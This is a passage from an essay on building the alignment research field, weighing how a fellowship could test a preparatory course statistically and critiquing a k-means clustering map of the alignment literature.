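A programme could measure the saving by giving half of its fellows, chosen at random, a preparatory course and a test before they arrive. If the time fellows take to get up to speed has a standard deviation of three weeks, the programme would need about 140 fellows in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average saving of one week at the usual significance level. But if preparation halved Dovetail's three months, about six in each group would be enough, which three rounds of a four-person fellowship would provide. The programme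 would also have to count the weeks fellows spent on the course against any saving.

### Maps of the alignment literature

A shared syllabus would be of limited use if alignment theorists worked in separate groups with little to say to one another. For *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner and colleagues collected the existing research and used a computer to sort it by its text. The paper describes a fast-growing field with several subfields developing in parallel, which young researchers found hard to enter because it was so difficult to get a clear view of the research.

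They divided the literature into five clusters: AI agents that act in real or simulated environments; systems that don't act as agents, such as classifiers and language models; human values and preferences; governance; and foundational work, which tries to build theoretical frameworks to guide the rest of the field. Most of what alignment theorists do would belong in the foundational cluster.

The researchers chose the number of clusters, five. Their method, k-means, produces as many clusters as the user requests and puts each item in the cluster whose average is closest, so it would find clusters even in a field with no divisions. For example, its best split of the whole numbers from 1 to 10 into two clusters would be 1 to 5 and 6 to 10, although 5 is as close to 6 as it is to 4.

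The analysis suggests that the field's boundaries are gradual. Theoretical work appeared mostly on the AI Alignment Forum and applied work mostly on a preprint server, but there was a smooth transition between them, and some authors were prominent in more than one cluster. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) reuses the five clusters, so it doesn't independently confirm them. It notes that alignment researchers still differ in how they divide up the problem and name its parts.

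These maps are also too coarse to show how far apart the theorists' research agendas are. Papers on programs that reason about proofs and papers on the geometry of learning could both count as foundational, even if no one could referee both. Authors can also use the same words to mean different things. A paper that used "inner alignment" in the 2019 sense might be placed near one that used it in the broad sense, while a probabilist's paper on martingales could be placed far from a LessWrong essay on conservation of expected evidence, a closely related idea. Authors who appear in several clusters are better evidence that people can communicate across the field, because they have had to write for the readers of each.
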